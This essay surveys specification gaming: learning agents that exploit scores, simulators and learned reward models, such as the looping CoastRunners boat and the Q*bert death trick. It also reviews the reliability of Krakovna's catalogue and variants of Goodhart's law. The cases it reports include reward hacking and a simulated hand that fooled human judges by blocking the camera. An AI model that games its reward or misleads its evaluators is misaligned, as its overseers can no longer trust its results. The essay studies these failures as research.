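Between 2013 and 2019, researchers who trained neural networks to play video games and control simulated robots saw many of the same exploits that researchers using evolutionary search had seen. Some published the failures, with video.

Deep reinforcement learning uses a neural network with several layers to estimate the value of each action, or to choose actions directly. A table of values would need an entry for every state, which is impractical when the state is a picture on a screen. Games became a common test because they take few resources to run and come with a score that can serve as the reward. But *AI Finds A Way* points out that game designers created those scores to teach and reward human players. A person usually also knows what the game is about.

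### Points that could be earned again

Most people would say the aim of the boat-racing game CoastRunners is to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats. However, players earn points by hitting targets along the route, and the score does not directly count progress around the course. In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Clark and Amodei describe training an agent on this score, which they had assumed would reflect finishing the race.

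The agent found an isolated lagoon with three targets that reappeared some time after a boat hit them. It turned in a large circle, timing its laps to hit each target just as it reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet its score averaged 20% more than human players achieved and was higher than any boat could earn by completing the course normally. The post doesn't specify the learning algorithm, the number of training runs or who the human players were, so the 20% is a rough figure.

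Later accounts disagree about where the targets came from. Krakovna and colleagues describe them as a shaping reward that changed the optimal policy. OpenAI's first-hand account, which is better evidence, says that they were part of the game's own scoring and that nobody at the company added them. The targets may have guided human players around the course, much as a shaping reward would, but the agent had no separate reward for finishing that potential-based shaping could have preserved. The mistake was using the score as a proxy for winning the race.

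The result depended as much on the course layout as on the scoring rule, so a designer could not have predicted it from the rule "points for targets" alone. If the targets had not reappeared, the agent could have scored only three hits in the lagoon. *AI Finds A Way*, which wrongly calls CoastRunners an Atari game, argues that the agent would probably not have circled forever if the targets had been elsewhere or there had been no lagoon.

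The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge is a 2019 benchmark in which each soldier in a small battle has its own learning agent. Its designers added a reward for damage to enemy units' hit points and shield points. The Protoss, one of the game's three races, have shields that recover over time. Mikayel Samvelyan, one of the designers, recalls in *AI Finds A Way* that the agents repeatedly let enemy units recover their shields and then damaged them again, when they could have killed them. If a unit has 50 hit points and 50 shield points, for instance, killing it outright gives a reward of 100, while every full recovery of its shields makes another 50 available. Subtracting reward for each shield point the enemy regained would have cancelled that gain, just as a penalty for riding away from the goal does for the bicycle.

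In the Atari game Q\*bert, an agent learned a loop that included the player's own death. The player hops around a pyramid of cubes, changing their colour, while enemies chase the player. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) trained networks on the game's score using an evolution strategy instead of reinforcement learning. In each round, their program made 798 randomly altered copies of a network with 1.7 million adjustable numbers, played a game with each and combined the best 50 into the next network.

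One of the resulting players collected some points and then stopped trying to complete the level. Instead, it waited until an enemy was beside it and jumped off the pyramid, and the enemy followed. The player lost a life, but killing the enemy earned enough points for an extra one, so it could repeat the trick indefinitely. Chrabaszcz and colleagues had deliberately allowed strategies that span several lives, as this one does, by not ending training games at the first lost life.

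### Gaps in the simulated world

A second Q\*bert player exploited a bug. After completing the first level, it jumped from platform to platform, seemingly at random. The game did not advance to the second level, but the platforms began to blink and the score rose to nearly a million within the time limit. Chrabaszcz and colleagues could not explain why. The trick was also unreliable. With the same network and slightly different openings, 22 of 30 test games ended with a low score. The average over all 30 was 263,242, about what eight scores near a million would give if the other 22 were zero. The other two training runs with the same settings averaged 16,673 and 5,137, so reporting only the best score would have been misleading about the method.

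Some exploits served the scientific purpose of the hide-and-seek experiments by Baker and colleagues at OpenAI. Two teams of agents played in a simulated space with movable boxes, ramps and walls, and each team's reward depended only on hiding or finding. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019) reports up to six successive strategies, none of which the researchers rewarded directly. The hiders learned to build shelters after about 25 million games, and the seekers learned to climb in using ramps after another 75 million.

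Other behaviour depended on gaps in the environment, which *AI Finds A Way* describes:

- In early versions the playing area had no edge. The hiders picked up a wall and ran backwards forever, holding it between themselves and the seekers. The researchers enclosed the area and added a penalty for leaving it.
- Seekers climbed onto a box and "surfed" it to the hiders' shelter. The simulator let an agent apply a force to itself whether or not it was standing on the ground, so it could move the box while on top of it.
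- Hiders pushed ramps into a corner at just the right angle, which sent them through the wall and out of the seekers' reach.

Running away would work in any endless field, but the other two strategies depend on faulty physics. The reward was reasonable in all three cases, since the hiders did stay hidden and the surfing seekers did get in. The paper counts box surfing as a stage of the competition, even though the researchers had hoped for strategies that people might use.

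Agents can also exploit a reward given only for the final result. Jakob Foerster recalls in *AI Finds A Way* that in early StarCraft experiments without shaping, rewards rose and training seemed to be going to plan. When the researchers watched the battles, they found that the agents had learned to run out of the area where the software let them control their soldiers. Outside it, StarCraft's own computer player took over and fought competently for them. The researchers then changed what happened at the boundary.

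Krakovna and colleagues argue that such cases are more than simulator bugs. They discuss a simulated walker that hooked its legs together and slid along the ground, which they attribute to a wrong assumption about the simulator's physics. The designer of a real traffic-routing system might similarly assume that the road network's software has no security holes. Such assumptions are hard to check because they are often details that never occurred to the designer.

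### The Lego brick that flipped over

Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a Lego brick and stack it on another. Each attempt lasted 150 steps, or 7.5 seconds. With a reward only for stacked bricks, the arm never learned the task, so the researchers rewarded the stages along the way. Their full reward had five parts:

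| Part | Condition | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Approaching the brick | Rises as the fingers get closer | 0 to 0.125 |
| Reaching the brick | The point between the fingertips is in a box around it | 0.125 |
| Grasping | The brick is at least 3 cm above the table | 0.25 |
| Carrying | Rises as the held brick nears its place on the other brick | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| Stacking | The bricks are stacked | 1 |

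The stages of the reward had to be close enough together for the arm to learn the whole task. With rewards only for grasping and stacking, the arm slowly learned to grasp. Adding a reward for reaching made this much faster, but the arm still didn't learn to stack. It learned the whole task only when the reward included the two smoothly rising parts.

While designing these parts, the researchers ran into several failures. In one, the arm grasped the brick in a way that made stacking impossible. In another, it held on to the brick because letting go would end the grasping reward before the stacking reward began. In a third, it flipped the brick over because the program calculated the grasping reward from the wrong reference point. Krakovna and colleagues describe that reward as the height of the brick's bottom face, which the arm could raise by turning the brick upside down instead of lifting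 it.

The flip therefore came from an error in one part of a draft reward. Popov and colleagues do not describe a separate fix for it. In the final version, the brick had to be 3 centimetres above the table, a height they considered possible only if the arm was holding it. Krakovna and colleagues suggest also requiring the top face to be above the bottom face and the brick to line up with the one below. They warn that it is easy to leave out a condition like these.

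The sizes of the rewards also discouraged stopping halfway. The arm received a reward at every step, so holding the brick just short of its place could earn at most 150 × 0.5 = 75, while stacking it within the first 50 steps earned at least 100. The reward was not potential-based, but it worked here because the last stage had a much larger reward than any earlier one. In 1,000 tests from random starting positions, the trained arm stacked the bricks 95.5% of the time.

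Popov and colleagues also trained the arm without the intermediate rewards. They started each practice attempt at a random point along a successful attempt by an already trained controller, so the arm was sometimes only a few steps from success. The reward for stacking alone was then enough, and the agent learned the task within a million steps in every run. The method needs a demonstrator that can already do the task, but it leaves no partial reward to exploit.

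### Learning the reward from people

Another response was to derive rewards from human behaviour or judgement instead of writing them by hand. In an early attempt in 2013, the programmer Tom Murphy wrote software that examined a recording of a person playing a Nintendo game and found values in the game's memory that tended to rise as the person made progress. The software, which used neither a neural network nor reinforcement learning, then tried out sequences of button presses and chose those that raised these values. In Tetris it stacked the pieces badly, then paused the game just before the last piece would have ended it, and left it paused. Losing would have reduced its score on the learned objective, and pausing prevented that.

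Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, asked people to compare behaviour instead. Their system trains a reward model, a neural network that estimates the reward for each moment, alongside the agent:

1. The agent acts, and the program cuts its behaviour into clips one or two seconds long.
2. A person watches two clips and picks the better one, calls them equal or declines to compare them.
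3. The program adjusts the reward model to fit all the comparisons so far.
4. The agent learns from the model's estimates as if they were ordinary rewards, and the cycle continues.

For the third step, the program adds up the estimated rewards in each clip. With R₁ and R₂ for the two totals, the model's probability that a person will prefer the first clip is

P = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

If the totals are 2 and 1, P is about 0.73. The program calculates a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's actual choice. The penalty is 0.31 if the person picks the first clip and 1.31 if they pick the second. Reducing the total penalty raises the estimates for the kinds of moments that people prefer. The researchers also allowed for a 10% chance that a person answers at random.

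With 700 human comparisons, agents on simulated robot tasks did nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. Results on Atari games were more mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons. Learning from comparisons was most useful for behaviour that is easy to recognise but hard to define. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that the researchers spent two hours writing a reward function for the same trick and got a less elegant backflip.

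### Exploits that fresh feedback repaired

When the program collected all its comparisons at the start of training, agents sometimes behaved strangely. In Pong, a simple table-tennis game, one agent learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and it played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence. Christiano and colleagues explain that a trained agent reaches situations an untrained one does not. A reward model fitted only to early behaviour captures part of the true reward, and an agent can do well on that part while neglecting the rest.

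Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, tested this more directly on nine games. They gave agents recordings of an expert player and up to 6,800 comparisons between clips of play. In most runs, a program replaced the human judge and chose whichever clip had earned more points in the game. The agent never received the game's score, but the researchers could compare that score with the reward model's estimates.

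The researchers took the reward model from their most successful run on each game, froze it and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better in any game, even though it had a finished reward model from the start, and it did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. As training went on, the estimated reward rose sharply while the game score collapsed. The model had been trained on comparisons of the first agent's behaviour and was good enough for that agent, but the new agent found loopholes in it. Some of these probably involved timing, since the models matched the true reward less closely over short periods than over long ones.

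New comparisons corrected such errors in the reward model. When an agent began to exploit an error, clips of the exploit appeared among those awaiting comparison, the judge rated them poorly, and the reward model changed in response. Game scores sometimes fell while the model's reward estimates rose, especially when the judge made mistakes, but Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only when the reward model was no longer updated. They concluded that continuing feedback is effective against reward hacking in Atari games.

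### Errors that came from the feedback

That repair works only if the judge can recognise the exploit. In one of OpenAI's tasks, a simulated robot hand had to grasp a ball while people judged it from video clips. The hand instead moved between the camera and the ball, so it only appeared to be grasping the ball. More comparisons from the same camera would have reinforced this behaviour, because the reward model was correctly learning what the judges approved of. OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped people judge depth.

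Positions that looked like grasping earned more reward, so training made them more common. The agent needed no information about cameras or people for this to happen. *AI Finds A Way* describes the result as a model learning "to deceptively shape" what a person sees, but "deceptively" suggests more than is needed to explain the behavior.

Human judges can also reward the wrong behaviour even when they can see it properly. Ibarz and colleagues repeated some of their runs with human judges in place of a program, and the humans did clearly worse in three games. In Montezuma's Revenge, the judge marked down deaths, which the game's score does not penalise, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout, the judge cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent sometimes benefited from letting the ball drop and getting an easy hit when play restarted. Judges also preferred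 clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring. This was meant to help, but it created "reward pits", where the agent repeated the same useless behaviour. The judges made the same kind of shaping errors as designers do, but introduced them one comparison at a time.

People chose the wrong clip in 5 to 10% of comparisons. These mistakes had little effect in most games but did serious damage in Montezuma's Revenge.

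Comparisons also carry little information about how much better one outcome is than another. A person who prefers 100 points to 10 gives the same answer as one who prefers 11 to 10. In Seaquest, the player commands a submarine that must surface for air. The agents never learned to surface, even with accurate comparisons from the program. Ibarz and colleagues had replaced the signal that a game was over with a small penalty, and the agent could more than make up for it by shooting enemies during the extra time underwater. The comparisons also didn't show how much more it was worth to bring rescued divers to the surface. The agents scored about 500, while a similar agent trained on the game's score reached 12,400, though that agent received far more reward information.

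### Training inside a learned simulator

In *World Models* (2018), Ha and Schmidhuber had a program learn the environment instead of the reward. Their agent had to dodge fireballs in a scenario from the video game Doom, earning 1 point for each time step it survived, up to 2,100. They recorded 10,000 games played at random, then trained one neural network to compress each picture into 64 numbers and another to predict the next 64 numbers and whether the player would die. Together these networks simulated the game, and Ha and Schmidhuber trained a small controller with 1,088 adjustable numbers entirely inside the simulation.

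In early experiments, the controller learned to move in ways that stopped the simulated monsters from firing. If a fireball began to form, the controller moved in a way that made it disappear. No movements have these effects in the real game. The reward correctly measured survival, which was the goal, but the simulator was wrong about situations that rarely occurred in the random games. The controller also received the simulator's internal state as an input, which made such errors easier to find.

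The researchers' remedy was to make the simulator less predictable. A setting called the temperature controls how much randomness goes into each prediction. They trained a controller at each of five temperatures and then tested it in the real game:

| Temperature | Average survival in the simulator | Average survival in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
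| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

A player that moved at random survived for 210 steps in the real game, so the controllers with nearly perfect scores in the simulator had learned nothing useful. At the lowest temperature, the simulated monsters failed to fire whatever the controller did, so this was not really an exploit. At higher temperatures, a trick that depended on one particular error worked less often, and skills that carried over to the real game became more valuable, but too much randomness made the simulator too hard to learn in. The results varied widely from game to game, so the exact best temperature means little.

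For harder tasks, *World Models* suggests running the trained controller in the real game, recording what happens, retraining the simulator on the recordings, and repeating the process. This would correct the simulator in the situations the controller reaches, much as new human comparisons correct a reward model. It would not need a human judge, because the real game would show whether the monsters fired.

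## How was the catalogue of cases compiled, and how reliable is it?

Most of the cases described so far appear in a public spreadsheet that Victoria Krakovna started in April 2018. Most entries have a good source, but several differ from their source in important ways, and the list cannot be used to estimate how common specification gaming is.

### From scattered lists to one spreadsheet

In *Specification gaming examples in AI*, Krakovna (2018) merged several existing lists. Lehman and colleagues had released their collection of first-hand accounts the month before. The writer Gwern Branwen had compiled another list for *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an essay about a popular story that probably never happened. Alex Irpan had included some cases in a February 2018 essay on the difficulties of deep reinforcement learning, and Catherine Olsson contributed others.

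Krakovna gave each case a row with a title, a short description, the authors, a link to the original source, a video or image if there is one, and a credit for whoever found the case. Anyone can propose a case through an online form. Krakovna accepts it only if the behaviour is clearly a hack, and she sometimes shortens or clarifies the description.

The list began with 30 entries and soon gained 20 more through the form. Krakovna and colleagues put it at around 60 in April 2020. A copy from April 2024, *Specification Gaming Examples*, has 62 and mainly covers the period before chatbots. Only one entry concerns a language model, and only one has a source later than 2019, a 2021 paper in which a simulated running robot caused a numerical overflow.

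Krakovna has also removed at least one case. In November 2018, Hackaday's *The Naughty AIs That Gamed The System* described an entry about a skin cancer classifier that treated a ruler in the photograph as a sign of malignancy. The 2024 copy does not include that entry, but still has the similar case of the networks that sorted mushrooms by the order in which they appeared.

When the list had about 50 entries, Krakovna reviewed its influence and found that it had caught on more than she expected for something that had taken her only about ten hours. She thought people liked it because it was fun to read, kept to a standard format and accepted contributions. She had also found it useful in arguments. People who hear of a single case tend to reply that the designer can just close the loophole, but she found that this reply sounds much weaker after 50 cases.

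That argument is only partly convincing. The 50 loopholes belong to many different tasks, and designers often closed theirs with a single change, as Vamplew did with the Lego robot. The list does show that designers in many different settings failed to foresee the loophole. People still use it for this purpose, with forum posts linking to *Specification gaming examples in AI* as recently as July 2026.

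### Where the entries come from

The table sorts the 62 entries in the 2024 copy by the kind of page they give as the original source and by the kind of learner:

| Original source | Reinforcement learning | Evolutionary search | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research paper | 18 | 20 | 3 | 41 |
| Post by a laboratory or research group | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Video | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Journalism | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
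| Personal blog | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Company page, slides, bug report or social media post | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Forum comment | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 30 | 25 | 7 | 62 |

Not all 41 papers went through peer review. Eighteen of the links lead to a preprint server, where researchers can post papers without review, although journals and conferences later published several of those papers.

The catalogue's totals can't show which kind of learner is more prone to gaming, because the split between types mostly reflects what researchers were using at the time. Evolutionary search accounts for 11 of the 16 entries from before 2010, and reinforcement learning for 27 of the 46 later ones. The split also reflects who collected the cases. Lehman and colleagues supplied 14 of the 25 evolutionary cases, and they asked only researchers in digital evolution.

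The catalogue also divides cases into entries inconsistently. Karl Sims's creatures and Tom Murphy's Nintendo software have three entries each, and the 62 entries come from about 52 projects. The hide-and-seek agents have a single entry that covers four different exploits.

### Entries compared with their sources

Randløv and Alstrøm wrote that their bicycle agent circled the starting point, but in Krakovna's entry it circles the goal. Branwen's list has the entry's sentence word for word, so Krakovna evidently copied the mistake from there. The mistake makes the case harder to understand, because a bicycle on a circle centred on the goal never gets closer to it and would earn no reward for progress.

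Branwen's list credits the story of the vibrating soccer robot to David Andre and Astro Teller, as told in the 1999 paper by Ng, Harada and Russell. The spreadsheet drops that credit and names only Ng and colleagues, who were reporting someone else's experience. Andre and Teller also evolved a RoboCup team with a strict ceiling on the credit for kicking the ball. They may have set that ceiling because of what they had seen, though this is a guess.

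According to the spreadsheet, Eurisko won its war game with a very large number of "stationary and defenseless ships". By Lenat's own account, most of the ships in the 1981 fleet were slow but armed and heavily armoured. The entry names Lenat as the author but links to a magazine article about him.

One entry may not describe an exploit. It concerns a program that learned to play the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge and came to "exploit a flaw in the emulator to make a key re-appear". An emulator is software that imitates an old games console. The phrase comes from OpenAI's notes on the program's code, and the entry cites OpenAI's July 2018 blog post, *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a single demonstration*. But Salimans and Chen (2018), in a December paper with the same title, called the returning key "a feature of the game that was unknown to us". The key comes back after enough time has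 passed.

Salimans and Chen describe themselves as novices at the game, which may explain the confusion, since the key's return could easily look like a bug to people who did not know that it returns. They had recorded themselves playing one long game, using a tool that let them rewind and correct their mistakes, and trained the program from points along that recording. The program beat their score, with 74,500 points to their 71,500, partly by collecting more diamonds. The spreadsheet still includes the entry, now with a note that the key's return may be intentional.

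A few other entries fit Krakovna's rule poorly. The "superweapons" entry, about computer-controlled enemies in the game Elite Dangerous, quotes an explanation that a networking fault merged the properties of different weapons. That explanation doesn't involve a program learning to exploit a score. Thompson's tone-detecting circuit is also on the list, although it was a legitimate solution.

The "timing attack" entry has the weakest sourcing. A genetic algorithm meant to classify images supposedly inferred the right labels from where each image was stored on the hard drive. This could happen if images of one class were stored together and took a slightly different time to load. The only source is a 2013 Hacker News comment on an article about how Microsoft ranked its employees. Branwen's list links to the same comment and gives no other source.

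Mistakes like these are unsurprising, because ten hours for 50 entries comes to 12 minutes each, which is too short to read most of the papers. The selection was still stricter than in some earlier lists. The 2024 copy leaves out three anecdotes that Irpan had repeated from other researchers and acknowledged were second-hand, including one about a robot hand that threw a hammer at a nail. It also leaves out a story from Branwen's list about a Mars mission planner whose best plan was to kill two thirds of the crew.

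### The neural network that detected tanks

Branwen's essay takes its title from an anecdote without a source. In the story, the US Army trained a neural network to find tanks in photographs. The network did perfectly on the first photographs but failed on new ones. It had learned to recognise the weather, because all the pictures with tanks were taken on cloudy days and all the others on sunny days.

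Branwen collected versions of the story from several decades and found that they disagree about almost everything. The tanks are American, Soviet or made of plywood, and the research takes place in the 1960s, the 1980s or during the Gulf War. In some versions the sun shines on the tanks, and in others on the empty fields. None can be traced to a report of the experiment.

In the early 1960s, Laveen Kanal and colleagues at the company Philco-Ford built a system to recognise tanks in aerial photographs. Kanal recalled in 1991 that it worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports. A 1962 study by the group described processing the images to remove differences in overall brightness, so the system probably could not have relied on the weather.

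The computer scientist Edward Fredkin may have started the tank story by accident. In a 2013 email, he recalled a talk in Los Angeles, about half a century earlier, on a network that could detect tanks. At the end, he suggested that the network had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. Branwen thinks that people repeated this objection until it was taken for an actual result, and that Kanal's group could not correct them because its reports were secret. This account is plausible, but nobody has confirmed that the talk was about Kanal's system.

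The story also became more certain in print. Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus told it in a 1992 article as "the legend of one of connectionism's first applications". In a book from the same year, Hubert Dreyfus told it without the word "legend". *Detecting Tanks*, a blog post about a separate search, considers a well-known set of military images as a possible origin of the story but rejects it because the 1992 article came first.

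A newer story changed even faster. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a faulty classifier that told wolves from dogs by the snow in the background, to test whether people could spot the fault. By the following year, a writer was presenting the fault as an accident.

Mistakes of this kind do happen. Thomas Dietterich, a machine learning researcher, worked on a project to identify 54 classes of insects. Student assistants photographed the insects in alcohol, one class at a time. Different bubbles formed on different days, and the classifier learned to tell the classes apart by the bubbles. A story can therefore illustrate a real problem without being true, so a believable mechanism does not establish that the timing attack happened. The tank story is not in Krakovna's spreadsheet, and Branwen argues that people should use real cases instead.

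### What the list can support

Of the 62 entries, 49 have a paper or a research group's post behind them. The other 13 rest on informal sources such as videos, news stories, blogs and forum comments. Twenty-eight entries have a video or image. A video is good evidence that the behaviour occurred, though it cannot establish what the reward function was. The errors above affect details, and correcting them would remove only a few cases. The list is therefore strong evidence that specification gaming happens with many kinds of task and learner.

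However, some papers in the source column give only a partial account. Three entries cite Sims's 1994 paper, which warns that creatures will find and exploit any bug that leaks energy. The fuller descriptions of the twitching and the colliding body parts appeared more than twenty years later, in the collection by Lehman and colleagues.

The list cannot show how often gaming happens, because it does not give the total number of experiments. Sixty-two cases would be 10% of 620 experiments but 0.01% of 620,000. Krakovna and colleagues may be right to call these behaviours "common", but the number of examples they give in the same sentence does not establish it.

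It is also unclear whether the list overstates or understates gaming. Contributors send in striking stories, not reports of agents that learned their tasks normally, which makes gaming look more common and more dramatic than it is. But an agent that takes a small shortcut may not count as a clear hack, and an exploit that nobody notices can't be listed. Krčah's pole-shaped creatures, for example, would be missing if he had looked only at their scores.

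Some of the original papers report how often an exploit occurred, which the spreadsheet omits. *Go-Explore* (2019) describes a program that explores Montezuma's Revenge by returning to places it has already reached and trying random moves from there. It completed the first level in 57 of 100 runs. In 51 of those 57, its highest-scoring sequence of moves used a little-known bug that keeps the player in a treasure room, where gems worth 1,000 points go on appearing. The researchers had to filter out these sequences before training the final agent.

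In the spreadsheet, this bug takes up one row, the same as the far less reliable one that the Q\*bert player found.

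## What do the cases have in common?

Amodei and colleagues argued in 2016 that bad objectives have general causes, such as goals that an agent can observe only in part, and that these causes make a good objective hard for anyone to choose. They were answering the objection that each bad objective is one person's lapse, to be fixed by choosing a better one next time. A reader could raise the same objection here and conclude that the bicycle, the racing boat and the falling towers in the catalogue have only a careless designer in common.

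The cases support that reply, because nearly all of them meet the same four conditions:

- The score differs from the designer's intention for some behaviour.
- The learner can reach that behaviour.
- The search is strong enough to find it.
- Nobody checks the result except by the score.

### Which conditions are necessary?

Specification gaming requires a gap between the score and the intention almost by definition, since a learner that does well on a perfect measure has done the job. But the gap explains little, because nearly every score has one. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), Skalse and colleagues prove that, trivial exceptions aside, two reward functions always conflict somewhere if the agent can choose any policy. They conclude that designers who rely on reward functions have to prevent hacking by limiting either the available policies or the optimisation.

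Designers can easily misjudge which policies are available, because they think more about individual actions than about their combined effect. Vamplew's Lego robot had no reverse action, yet it backed up by alternating two others. *AI Finds A Way* describes a case where a rule had blocked an odd behaviour. In a standard test, a simulated humanoid has to walk forward, and the trial ends if its torso drops below a set height. This rule exists mainly to save computing time and make learning easier. Batra and colleagues, who were collecting as many different gaits as possible, removed it. They had thought it impossible to move with both feet off the ground the whole time, but the robot fell over and learned to glide along on its hips, with its feet hardly touching the ground.

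Rarer exploits take a stronger search to find. If one in a thousand randomly generated candidates triggers a bug worth more than any legitimate score, a program that tries 10 candidates has a 1% chance of finding the bug. The chance rises to 63% with 1,000 candidates and to over 99% with 5,000. Luck also matters. Only one of three Q\*bert training runs with the same settings found the blinking platforms. A weak search may find only the exploit, since falling over, for example, is simpler than walking. Lehman and colleagues observe that evolution often finds a loophole more easily than the intended solution.

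Exploits can arise even when someone independently checks the results, but the lack of such a check allows them to last. H59's rating rose even though Lenat checked Eurisko's results daily. Many of the other cases are known only because someone eventually watched the learner or inspected its output.

A check also stops being independent once it decides which candidates survive. Charles Ofria encountered this problem with digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves and compete. He wanted to stop them from evolving to replicate faster so he could study a different effect. After each mutation, his system measured the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment and deleted the mutant if it replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates held steady for a while and then rose again. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved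 to stop replicating when those inputs appeared.

Ofria then varied the inputs, but the organisms evolved to perform only sometimes the tasks that sped up their replication. An organism that performed such a task half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each line of descent and removing any organism that would have replicated faster than its ancestors.

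### Are they sufficient?

Even when all four conditions hold, gaming occurs only if the unwanted behaviour also scores better than the alternatives. The toy-tidying robot can lift toys back out of the box at any discount factor, but at 0.9 it earns more reward by tidying up.

A real example comes from Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and make tools. OpenAI researchers trained agents first on videos of people playing and then with rewards for obtaining items. According to *AI Finds A Way*, a player could click on an item in the recipe book, close the window early, and see the item appear in the inventory without having made it. The item was useless, but the reward function still counted it. An agent that started from a broad collection of videos learned this trick and never made a pickaxe. Another, which started from the opening minutes of people's games, made real tools,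 and these led to larger rewards later. Both agents could have used the trick, but it was a poor choice for the second, which could already get more reward by making tools.

To predict gaming, a designer therefore has to compare the best unwanted behaviour with the best intended behaviour that the learner is likely to find. This is much harder than noticing a gap in the reward function.

### Where the gap lies

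In most of the cases, the mismatch between the score and the designer's intention arose in one of five places: an added reward that the learner could collect repeatedly, a proxy for the outcome, a sensor or scoring program, a simulator that differed from the world it represented, or a learned reward model. The last column of the table gives the assumption that failed in each case. These assumptions are inferred from the results, since designers rarely wrote them down.

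| Case | Location of the gap | Assumption that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Bicycle that rode in circles | Added reward | The agent will not undo its progress |
| StarCraft agents that let shields recover | Added reward | Damage is permanent |
| CoastRunners boat | Proxy | A high score requires finishing the race |
| Sims's falling towers | Proxy | A creature has to walk to move fast |
| Vacuum cleaner that drove backwards | Sensor | Every collision presses a bumper |
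| Lego brick that flipped over | Scoring program | A brick's underside rises only when the arm lifts the brick |
| Program that deleted the answer files | Scoring program | Candidates leave the files alone |
| Sims's twitching swimmers | Simulator | Errors in the calculated motion stay small |
| Doom player in a learned simulator | Simulator | Monsters fire however the player moves |
| Atari agent with a frozen reward model | Learned reward model | The estimates hold for new behaviour |

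The fault in the case of the simulated hand that moved between the camera and the ball could be placed in either the learned reward model or the sensors. The model matched the judges' decisions, but the camera view had misled the judges. Adding depth cues to the scene fixed the problem, so the main fault was probably the camera view, which belongs with the sensors.

The StarCraft agents that ran out of bounds, which made the game's own computer player fight for them, are harder to classify. *AI Finds A Way* lists the case under weaknesses of the environment because the designers fixed it by changing what happened at the boundary. It adds that the case would have counted as a flawed reward if they had instead penalised the agents for handing over control. The agents' original behaviour would have been the same either way, so the classification here depends on how the designers fixed the problem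 rather than on what went wrong.

Sometimes the gap between the reward and the intended behavior exists only because several design choices coincide. Peter Whidden trained an agent to play Pokémon Red and, to make it explore, rewarded it for reaching screens unlike any it had seen before. Instead, it stayed in a spot in the starting town where animated water, flowers and passers-by kept changing the picture. The exploit required a reward for novelty, a moving background and an agent that saw raw pixels. Whidden fixed it by raising the threshold for what counted as new.

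### Goodhart's law

Researchers often explain such failures with Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse" when policymakers try to use it as a means of control. The popular version is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

The original wording suits only some of the cases, because it assumes that someone has already observed a regularity. Among people who play CoastRunners, a high score and a good finish presumably go together. Sims expected speed to go with walking, but he had no earlier population of creatures in which it did.

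Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which optimisation can break the link between a goal G and a measure M. The simplest is regressional, where the measure equals the goal plus random error:

M = G + ε

Selecting for a high M then also selects for a lucky error. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Taller players may be better on average, but the tallest is seldom the best. If G and ε are independent and follow bell curves centred on zero, the expected value of the goal for a candidate that scores m is

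E[G | M = m] = m × var(G) / (var(G) + var(ε))

where var is the variance, a measure of spread. With equal variances, a candidate that scores 10 is worth 5 on average. The Q\*bert player that found the blinking platforms shows a similar effect, since its best games scored far above its average. This variant cannot explain most gaming, however, because a higher score still means a better candidate on average. Sims's towers scored higher as they grew without getting any better at walking.

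The distribution of the errors makes a large difference. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that errors on a bell curve produce only a weak form of the law. But if the errors follow a power law, in which huge values are rare but far more common than on a bell curve, and have a thicker tail than the goal, then a higher score goes with a worse result among the top scorers. An exploitable bug resembles one of these huge errors. A Q\*bert score near a million, far above what the other two runs achieved, was a sign of a bug rather than skill.

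In the extremal variant, the search moves into a region where the usual relationship between measure and goal no longer holds. Lehman and colleagues recount that Marc Schoenauer used evolution to infer the layout of underground rock from the echoes of controlled explosions. The fitness function was a standard criterion in geology. The best layouts scored very well, but an expert rejected them at once because they were chaotic piles of many-sided rocks. The criterion had presumably worked for the layouts that geologists normally consider.

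Manheim and Garrabrant separate two causes of extremal failure. A model may be too simple to be accurate outside the range where people tested it, as with the carbon atoms that ended up in the same place. Or the measurement may behave differently past some threshold, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds beyond its design limit. Feldt's aircraft simulator, which recorded enormous forces as zero, had the second fault.

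Causal failure occurs when an agent changes the measure in a way that doesn't advance the goal. A teacher who alters test scores does this, and so did H59. It can also happen without tampering, if the measure and the goal share a cause. In CoastRunners, driving the boat along the course both hits targets and makes progress, but the agent hit targets without following the course. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes the same problem in language models. Informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so a reward model may learn to favour length, and training then produces longer answers that are no better.

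The adversarial variant involves a second party with a different goal. Ofria's organisms are the best early example, because he was selecting against fast replication while competition in the main environment selected for it. Manheim and Garrabrant also include the "cobra effect", named after a story about colonial India that may not be true. In the story, the authorities offered a reward for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to kill. The StarCraft agents that let enemy shields recover did much the same.

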